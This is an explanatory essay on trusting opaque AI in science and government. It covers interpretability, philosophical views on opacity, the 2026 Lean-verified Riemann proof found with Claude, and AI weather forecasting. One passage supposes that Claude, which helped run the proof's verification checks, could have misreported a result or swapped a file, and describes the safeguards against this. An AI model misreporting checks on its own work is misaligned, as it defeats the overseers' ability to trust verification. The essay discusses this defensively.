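# Whether AI systems that cannot explain their findings can be trusted in science and government

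## What it means for an AI system to be unable to explain a finding

An AI system is opaque when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Many AI systems now used in science are opaque even to the engineers who built them. They predict the shapes of proteins and sort the debris of particle collisions, and in November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Public bodies also use AI for tasks such as forecasting storms and reading mammograms. Philosophers were asking whether people should accept results they cannot follow long before these uses of AI, in debates about microscopes, computer simulations and computer-assisted proofs. The answer depends on what exactly is missing when a system cannot explain itself.

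### What a neural network stores

Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple rule f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The simplest case is the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it computes OR. Anyone can work out what this network does, because its two weights and threshold completely define its rule.

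*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, uses a larger network, which identifies handwritten digits. The network takes in the 784 pixels of a small image, passes them through two layers of 32 units, and ends in ten outputs, one for each digit. It has about 26,500 weights and biases, which start at more or less random values. During training, a program runs labelled images through the network, compares the outputs with the correct digit, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training on 60,000 images, the network identified 96.7% of 10,000 new ones correctly.

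No one wrote a description of a 7 into the network. As OpenAI put it in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Whatever the network has learned about sevens is spread across its weights.

A patient person could print all the weights and recompute any output by hand. But a weight of 0.08 between two units only measures how strongly one total feeds into another, and can't be read as a stroke or loop. When 3Blue1Brown, a website of animated mathematics lessons, drew the weights of a similar network (with 13,002 weights and biases) as pictures, the pictures looked "almost random", although the site had predicted that units in the first layer would pick out short edges for later layers to assemble into digits. A single unit, or neuron, also often encodes several unrelated concepts, so no one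 label fits it, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research (work that examines a trained model's internal workings to find out what it has learned).

A network made of numbers can still be readable. Goworek and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write out the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without training the network. Astra gave values to only about 4% of the weights and left the rest at zero. Two language models then independently translated the network back into ordinary code, and their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The network was readable because it followed a plan in which a few units predict where the ball will land and the next layer moves the paddle there.

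An AI system can find structure in a trained network's weights and still misidentify what that structure represents. Given the weights of a network trained on a Whac-A-Mole game, Astra correctly located all nine holes but said the player catches moles by stepping on them, when the player has to hit them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar gap in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a photograph-sorting network so that the vehicle classes sat where animals usually do. Claude still worked out which four outputs belonged together, but gave them the wrong names. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs.

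Ahmed's results come mostly from single runs of one model without tools, and the limit they show is changing quickly. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let Astra write programs to analyse, repair and alter small networks. Astra succeeded in all 448 trials in which the weights alone determine the right answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved weights learned from data. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29 of 30 trials chosen for their difficulty, of which Astra had passed 13. Plausibly, the meaning of a learned weight depends partly on the images the network was trained on, so a reader who has only the weights must reconstruct or guess that part.

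Some researchers instead train networks to be readable. OpenAI trained a language model with the great majority of its weights forced to zero and found a tiny circuit in it that closes a string in computer code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections. This is strong evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the result. However, the models are much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

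### Opacity and its levels

Much of the philosophical literature starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that bear on whether its result is justified. Which elements are relevant varies with the process. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know them all, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations whose calculations no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand.

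Under this definition, opacity depends on who is trying to understand a system and when. A network that nobody can understand this year may be partly understandable next year. The experiments with GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that a network people cannot understand may be less opaque to another AI system. That system's interpretation helps people only if they can check it, as they could check the Breakout program by running it beside the original.

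In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objected that Humphreys had put too much weight on speed. Every calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but a person can still go through it afterwards. Even someone who traces every step might not understand how the steps together produce the result. Creel proposed three levels at which a system can be transparent or opaque, and the digit reader illustrates each.

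An explanation at the level of the algorithm states the rule that turns the input into the output. The digit reader involves two algorithms. Textbooks fully describe the first, the training procedure, but nobody can state the second, the rule that training produced for deciding which digit an image shows.

The next level is the code that implements the algorithm. The digit reader's code is easy to understand because it is a short program that multiplies, adds and applies f, layer by layer. Large scientific programs are often harder to understand. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had not known about.

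An explanation may also need to cover the particular run, on a particular machine with particular data. Suppose a clerk feeds forms into a scanner sideways. The weights and the code are unchanged, but the answers are worthless, and only someone who looked at the scans would find the fault. In a similar case measured by Goworek and colleagues, a network that Astra had written for upright digits correctly identified 12% of digits rotated by a quarter turn, where blind guessing would give 10%. Creel's examples are cosmic rays that corrupt the data of balloon-borne telescopes, and scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending from past arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

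Creel argues that a system can be transparent at any one of these levels without being transparent at the others. For example, an agency that publishes the source code of its digit reader has told the public almost nothing about why the network classifies a given handwritten mark as a 7.

Creel sets aside opacity that comes from secrecy or from a user's lack of training. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used. COMPAS is closed to outsiders because a company owns it, and its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle. The distinction matters because a court could order a company to disclose a secret formula, but could not usefully order it to disclose a rule it does not know.

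### Three things that "explain" can mean

People who ask for an explanation may want any of three things. An *explanation of a finding* is an account of why the result is true. An *account of the process* describes how the system arrived at the result. *Reasons for a decision* are what an institution tells a person about why it decided their case as it did.

Explaining how an AI system reached a finding is different from explaining the finding itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. As Moti Mizrahi points out in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, it does not explain how the chain folds into that shape in water. A complete log of AlphaFold's arithmetic would give at least a bare account of how it reached its prediction, but would still leave folding unexplained. A chemist who worked out the physics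 of folding would have explained the shape without knowing any of AlphaFold's weights.

People, too, can describe how they reached a finding without justifying it. Mizrahi recalls the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé, who said that he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. His account describes where the idea came from but gives no reason to believe it.

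Reasons for a decision give the person affected something to contest, and they need not include any science or describe the software used. If a benefits office writes "your savings are above the limit", the claimant can argue that the savings figure is wrong or that the limit does not apply. If the office instead opened an investigation because a neural network gave the claim a high score, the claimant would have nothing to answer, even if the office handed over every weight in the network. European law gives people some right to reasons in such cases, but the extent of that right is disputed.

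A post-hoc explanation, which is an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards by a separate method, can be mistaken for any of the three. Creel describes one such method, LIME, applied to a system that diagnoses illness by weighing hundreds or thousands of small factors. LIME probes the system from outside, fits a much simpler model to its behaviour around one patient's case, and gives the doctor a rationale for the diagnosis. The rationale may be useful, but it comes from the simpler model and may not match what the diagnostic system did.

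### Checking a result, relying on it and trusting it

Verification means checking that a result is correct, by proof, test or track record, without needing to know why it is correct. Creel considers a computer-aided proof that breaks a theorem into thousands of cases. A reader could in principle check each case line by line, find no error, and still not understand how the cases combine or how much each contributes. That reader would have verified the theorem without having an explanation of it. Some scientists are content with this. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist interviewed by Claire Malone for *AI's black box problem* in the magazine Physics World, considers it more important to be able to reproduce a result than to interpret the model that produced it.

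Testing a system on sample cases establishes only how often it is right on similar cases, whereas a proof establishes the result itself. The digit reader's 96.7% accuracy means about 330 errors in 10,000 images, but a postal clerk cannot tell from that figure whether a particular envelope was misread. Test results can also mislead, because a network can score well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies medical images as cancer or not cancer from non-medical information included in the images by mistake. If the test images contain the same information, the test will not expose the fault, but an explanation of how the network reaches its answers might.

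To rely on a thing is to act on the expectation that it will work, as people do with kitchen scales and bridges. Trust, in the stricter sense that philosophers often use, is placed in someone who has taken on a responsibility and can be called to account for failing in it. If a pharmacist knowingly uses a broken scale, it is the pharmacist who has wronged the customer. Much of the literature on AI uses "trust" for both. When Doboszewski and Elder write that scientists can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, they mean what the stricter usage would call well-founded reliance. Under that usage, people can rely on an AI system, but trust applies to the people and institutions that built it, chose it and act on its output.

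### Two answers, and the questions to put to a case

One answer to the problem of opacity is computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may justifiably believe a system's results if its process yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings. People accepted what microscopes showed them on much the same basis. Doboszewski and Elder defend a version for astronomy in which scientists should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. Where such checks exist, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make the method interpretable.

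The opposing view is that people need understanding, or reasons that someone can be held accountable for, as well as a good record. Creel holds that scientists need transparency both to explain phenomena and to catch errors that no outside check would reveal. Mizrahi would let opaque systems suggest hypotheses but not justify them, partly because "the computer said so" lets people avoid responsibility when things go wrong. Ratti asks for control, by which he means that a tool's behaviour meets the standards of the discipline and that some scientist can trace how it reached its output. He treats control as a matter of degree and thinks scientists keep more of it than Humphreys feared. In government, there is a further reason to demand explanations, because a person whose claim is refused has a stake in knowing why, even if the refusal is correct.

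The choice between these answers matters most in core societal functions, which are services that many people depend on and cannot easily opt out of, such as weather forecasting, health screening, benefits, exams or defence. A pupil cannot ignore an exam grade the way someone can ignore a film recommendation they dislike.

Four questions distinguish such cases better than the word "opaque" does: who can check the result, how soon errors show, who bears the harm, and who must answer for it. When the digit reader misreads a postcode in a sorting office, the letter goes astray, and a carrier or an addressee notices within days. The harm is a late letter, and the postal service answers for it. If a benefits office used the same network, with the same 26,500 numbers, to read the incomes that claimants write on paper forms, a 1 read as a 7 could cut someone's payment for months. The claimant would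 bear the loss and might never learn that a machine had read the form, and the office and its software supplier might each blame the other.

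## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Alpöge posted a four-page announcement with it, but no paper that people could follow. By the next day the communities that maintain Lean and its library had declared the proof correct, although nobody could yet explain it in any detail. This makes it a good case for asking what an explanation would add to very strong verification.

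In the announcement, Alpöge said the paper was missing because it was more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The real figure was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he could not have produced anything readable anyway, and he bet that most of the material would prove unnecessary.

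*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the announcement, including Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two approaches that had worked together in a much simpler setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His one detailed example concerns an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument depends on functions vanishing many times over at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested making the chain about √X links long for primes up to X. This account describes how they worked, but a reader would still be far from knowing why the hypothesis is true.

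### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers thin out as numbers grow, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are below any x. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, and that at one trillion it is at most about 1.1 million.

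Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1 this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a standard procedure extends it to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part exactly ½. Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes, and the height of the wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually cause errors much larger than √x.

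Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Many of these results need a stronger version, the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which Alpöge's release also covers. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

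### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Thomas Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Papers written for people skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a proof in Lean must include every step, so people rarely attempted formal proofs of hard theorems before AI systems could write them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

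In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a specification, and a proof is an object that meets it. A proof that 10 is even, for example, consists of a number k and evidence that 10 = 2k. With k = 5, Lean's checker, a small program called the kernel, only has to multiply 2 by 5 and compare the result with 10. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A long proof joins many such pieces, and the kernel confirms that each one meets the specification where it is used.

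The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. Unlike Claude, it is not opaque, and other programmers have written their own versions of it from scratch. People can therefore accept the proof without trusting Claude, which is consistent with Moti Mizrahi's rule that opaque systems may suggest results but not justify them.

### Four criteria

The claim that a proof was "checked in Lean" can still mislead. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any such claim, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had recently released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code did not state or prove the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The Lean and Mathlib communities'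 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's questions as criteria.

The statement in Lean has to be the theorem that people care about. Buzzard gives a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The line is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities used a definition that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

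The code also has to compile, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. This takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported compiling Alpöge's library, and all obtained the same exported proof file.

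Next, the code has to prove that exact statement, not a similar one with the same name. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two programs then compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found that the statements matched.

The last criterion is that the proof is valid. A bug in Lean could let a false proof through, and an earlier bug had made its logic unsound, so the exported file was checked with several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. The exported file contains only data, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered with the checkers.

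### Sutherland's checks

Andrew Sutherland published his own results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the evening of the release. All 175,187 modules (Lean's term for files) compiled without errors, and Lean's kernel accepted every one when it rechecked them. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it in just under 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted the export's 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. Lean's own kernel was still checking the full export that evening and had accepted it by the next day.

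Sutherland also listed the axioms, the assumptions accepted without proof. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, under these axioms, equivalent statements count as equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and things declared equivalent can be treated as the same.

This list matters because a false proof can exploit flaws in other parts of Lean even when the kernel works correctly. In September the security firm Trail of Bits, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), showed a tiny fake proof that passed in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used. Two parts of Lean gave different results when cutting a piece out of a string of text, which created a contradiction from which anything can be proved. But the trick works only if Lean accepts its own compiler's results as proof, and that would add a fourth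 axiom to the list, while the Riemann proof has only three.

### What a person still has to read

No program can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts nineteen lines of statement in the release, plus the list of axioms. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line that breaks into five pieces:

| Lean | Meaning |
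|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

Without the third piece the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½. The fourth is there because every function in Lean has a value everywhere. The zeta function has no value at 1, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. David Loeffler's first version of the definition left the fourth piece out, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. Because it is not 0, the fourth piece makes no difference.

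A statement that is too weak is a more worrying mistake than a false one, because it would pass every check, while a false statement could have no valid proof. To rule out a weak statement, a reader must also trust or inspect Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which many people have used and examined. Other theorems are much harder to read. The crucial definitions for a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, run to about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

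The statements about Dirichlet L-functions have had less scrutiny, because they come from Alpöge's release and not from Mathlib. One covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it included real part 0, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros there.

### Whether checks run with Claude are independent

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Claude helped both to write the proof and to test it. The verdicts came from fixed programs, whose results do not depend on who runs them. If Claude had instead judged whether the argument was convincing, it could have repeated its own mistakes, which would have been a serious problem.

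Claude could in principle have misreported a result or swapped a file. Sutherland published logs, digital fingerprints of the files, and instructions for repeating the work, so anyone can check for either problem. The con-leche check takes under four minutes with 64 processor threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Some of the dozens of people who compiled the library may have used Claude too, but an error would have had to mislead all of them in the same way.

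Claude's help would weaken the check more if people relied on Claude, which is a co-author, to tell them whether those twenty lines express the hypothesis. This is another reason to prefer Mathlib's definition, which came from outside the project, and for people to read the Dirichlet lines themselves.

### Using the theorem without knowing why it holds

A test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 shows how much a person can do with a theorem they cannot explain. To test an odd number n, a person writes n − 1 as 2ᵏ × d, where d is odd, and chooses a base a that is not a multiple of n. They divide aᵈ by n and keep the remainder, then square it k − 1 times, dividing by n and keeping only the remainder each time. If n is prime, the list of remainders either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. Any other list proves that n is not prime.

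Take n = 561. Since 560 = 2⁴ × 35, the list for base 2 starts with the remainder of 2³⁵, which is 263, and continues 166, 67, 1. It neither starts with 1 nor contains 560, so 561 is not prime. (It is 3 × 11 × 17.)

Some composite numbers pass the test for some bases, so a single pass does not prove that a number is prime. The bases for which a composite number n passes all belong to a limited set that is closed under multiplication. Eric Bach showed that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, this set cannot contain every number up to 2(ln n)². A number that passes for every base up to that limit must therefore be prime. For a number of 2,048 bits, a common size in encryption, ln n is about 1,420, and the limit is about 4 million bases.

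Until November 2026, passing all 4 million tests showed that a number was prime only by assuming the generalised hypothesis, an assumption that is no longer needed. A programmer who relies on the tests needs to know what the theorem states, and needs the Dirichlet lines to be right, but doesn't need to know anything about theta lifts.

The proof did not make encryption keys any safer, though, because encryption software did not depend on it. The software usually checks whether a number is prime by testing it with a modest number of random bases. Each base has at most a one in four chance of missing a composite number, so 40 of them leave a chance of less than one in a trillion trillion. Since 2002 there has also been a reasonably fast test that needs no unproved hypothesis.

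### What is missing

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." He had also been unimpressed by Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from which he thought we learned nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But people already understood Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem, so a formal version could add little except certainty, whereas the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof.

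Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this lack affects what counts as a proof. Historically, mathematicians could grasp the ideas in proofs and pass them on. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs needed these properties to justify belief. A mathematician who understands a proof can, in principle, check it alone, and so has a reason to believe the theorem that does not rest on anyone's testimony. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust one another in practice, and that many regard formal proofs as the ideal for certainty. They think the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

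The Riemann proof shows that a result can be checked without being understood. Anyone with a large enough computer can check it without relying on a referee's word, although they do rely on the hardware and a few small programs. Many human proofs are harder to check independently. The original classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to well over 10,000 journal pages, which hardly anyone could check alone. But the Riemann proof was not intelligible when it appeared, and checking it successfully did not make it so.

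A readable proof can also be wrong. Soon after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released his own 940-page proof, written without AI. As McBurnett describes, about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. So certainty can't be the best reason to want an intelligible proof.

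The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) gives such a reason in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. In August he warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no person understood well enough to explain. Tao describes solving a problem as a series of stages. Once a proof has been found and verified, somebody has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest it and use it in their own work, and eventually it should enter the textbooks in its most natural form. He considers this last stage the most valuable, because many applications become feasible only once people have fully digested the theory. This stage also produced the material from which AI systems learned mathematics.

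Tao thinks that even a well-written AI proof may be hard to learn from. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down, but AI polishing can remove them.

His own rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a computer has verified it. By this standard the Riemann proof was incomplete on 20 November. Number theorists did not yet have what they usually want from a proof, which is help with the next problem. But the lack of an explanation is no reason to doubt the theorem, and Miller's test works just as well without one.

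### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have previously accepted proofs that nobody could follow in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced all possible maps to nearly two thousand configurations and used a computer to check them. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole proof, so believing it meant relying on something like an experiment. The theorem was nonetheless accepted, and Hales lists it among those with a formal proof.

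This precedent supports accepting the Riemann hypothesis as proved. It is a weaker reply to Buzzard or Tao, because Appel and Haken could explain why checking those configurations settled the question, even though there were too many for a person to check. In November 2026 nobody had a comparable overview of the Riemann proof, though Alpöge understood parts of its strategy.

A closer precedent involves the number theorist Peter Scholze, who had doubts about a difficult theorem of his own. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. People can therefore check a proof before they understand it, and checking it can help them understand it. In this case, however, Scholze was there to explain what he had been trying to do.

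### Relying on what other people understand

A more general reply to the critics is that science has always depended on other people's understanding. As the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out, no researcher can personally verify every result they use. An engineer uses theorems they cannot prove, and a number theorist cites papers from other branches of the subject. On this view, if it is reasonable to use a result that only a few strangers understand, it should also be reasonable to use one that nobody understands.

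Those strangers vouched for the result, which Lean does better than most referees. But they could also answer questions about which assumptions mattered, whether the method might work elsewhere, and whether somebody was misusing the theorem. On 20 November, a number theorist could not take such questions about the whole proof to any person. One could ask Claude, but no kernel would have checked its answer.

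So the argument holds for individual users but not for mathematics as a whole. A programmer can run Miller's test without understanding the proof, whether or not any expert understands it. But the usual division of labour assumes that someone understands the proof, and for a time nobody did. If AI systems produce proofs faster than people can study them, as Tao expects, such periods could become common and last much longer.

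### How far the explanations have come

In this case the gap began to close within days. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of about 300,000 lines, some 58 times shorter than the original. A compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Sutherland checked both versions. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively.

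McBurnett lists several attempts to explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page guide, which Claude and two other AI systems wrote at his direction, and then a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude and stated which steps are still taken on trust. These accounts are easier to read than the Lean code, but Lean does not verify them, so people must check that they describe the proof correctly.

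Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into fourteen components, links them to the Lean code, and summarises the strategy. The hard part is to show that, throughout long stretches of numbers, certain weighted sums over primes never exceed their expected values by much more than √x. A zero with real part greater than ½ would push the sums past that limit, so there are no such zeros. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none can have a real part less than ½ either. This much explains the finding, and a student could follow it. It is much harder to explain why the sums stay within the limit, and doing so draws on a large share of modern number theory.

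The neuroscientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. This was a surprise, because in March Tao had thought that solving such a problem would probably take either new mathematics or a link between fields that nobody had connected. In October he still considered such a problem beyond AI.

Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the proof's method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems that it had not yet formalised. This counts somewhat against Tao's view that people have to digest a proof before building on it, at least when AI systems do much of the work. Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof, but they have everything they need to try. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into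 a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

### A finding that outsiders cannot check

The public has much less evidence for a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies reported that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They have an obvious reason for secrecy, since the details could help attackers, but it leaves outsiders without a proof to run through a checker or even a precise statement of the result. The Record (December 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* that Britain's cybersecurity agency,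 which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat, but a bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption has no way to check that assessment.

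## AI weather forecasting in national services

Outsiders can check a weather forecast far more easily than an undisclosed flaw in encryption, because they can compare the forecast with the actual weather within days. Since 2025, public weather services in Europe and the United States have run AI forecasting models around the clock, although nobody can state the rule these models use to predict tomorrow's weather from today's. The services rely on the models because they score well. A record of good scores gives less certainty than a machine-checked proof, and it is least informative about kinds of weather that rarely appear in it.

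### How physical and learned forecasts work

A physical forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft measure only parts of it, so the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to the national services of its member states, combines these measurements with a short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The result, called the analysis, gives values such as temperature, wind and pressure at every point of a global grid. A supercomputer then uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate how these values will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. Individual thunderclouds are too small for the grid, so modellers add approximate formulas for them.

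Small errors in the analysis grow as the forecast runs. Weather services therefore also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. If 15 of 50 forecasts put a town above 35°C, the forecast chance is 30%.

A learned model has no equations of motion. Its training data usually come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's past weather, starting in 1979. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, describe one such model, FourCastNet, in a single line, which amounts to:

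x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t (for FourCastNet, 20 variables across the globe), M is a neural network and θ stands for its weights. Training works as it did for the digit reader, with a past state as the input and the ERA5 state six hours later as the correct answer. To make a forecast, the program feeds the latest analysis into the network, which predicts the weather six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in, and after 40 rounds it has a ten-day forecast.

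Learned models still depend on physical ones. ERA5 comes from a physical model that ECMWF adjusts to fit observations, and most learned forecasts start from a physical system's analysis. When ECMWF upgraded its physical system in May 2026, it had to adapt its AI model to the new analyses, and some scores fell, most of all in the Arctic, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. In November ECMWF began demonstrating real-time forecasts that a network makes directly from observations, without an analysis.

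### The services that run them

| System | Operational since | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single (ECMWF) | 25 February 2025 | One forecast |
| AIFS ENS (ECMWF) | 1 July 2025 | Ensemble of 51 |
| AIGFS (United States) | 17 December 2025 | One forecast |
| AIGEFS (United States) | 17 December 2025 | Ensemble of 31 |
| HGEFS (United States) | 17 December 2025 | Ensemble of 62, half AI and half physical |

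ECMWF provides round-the-clock support for its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which runs alongside its physical model. AIFS runs so fast that its forecasts reach users earlier (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). ECMWF introduced a second version on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded the physical model (ECMWF, 2026). The new version added ocean waves and more detail about the land surface. In December, Snell (2026) reported in *AIFS-SUBS* that an experimental version forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

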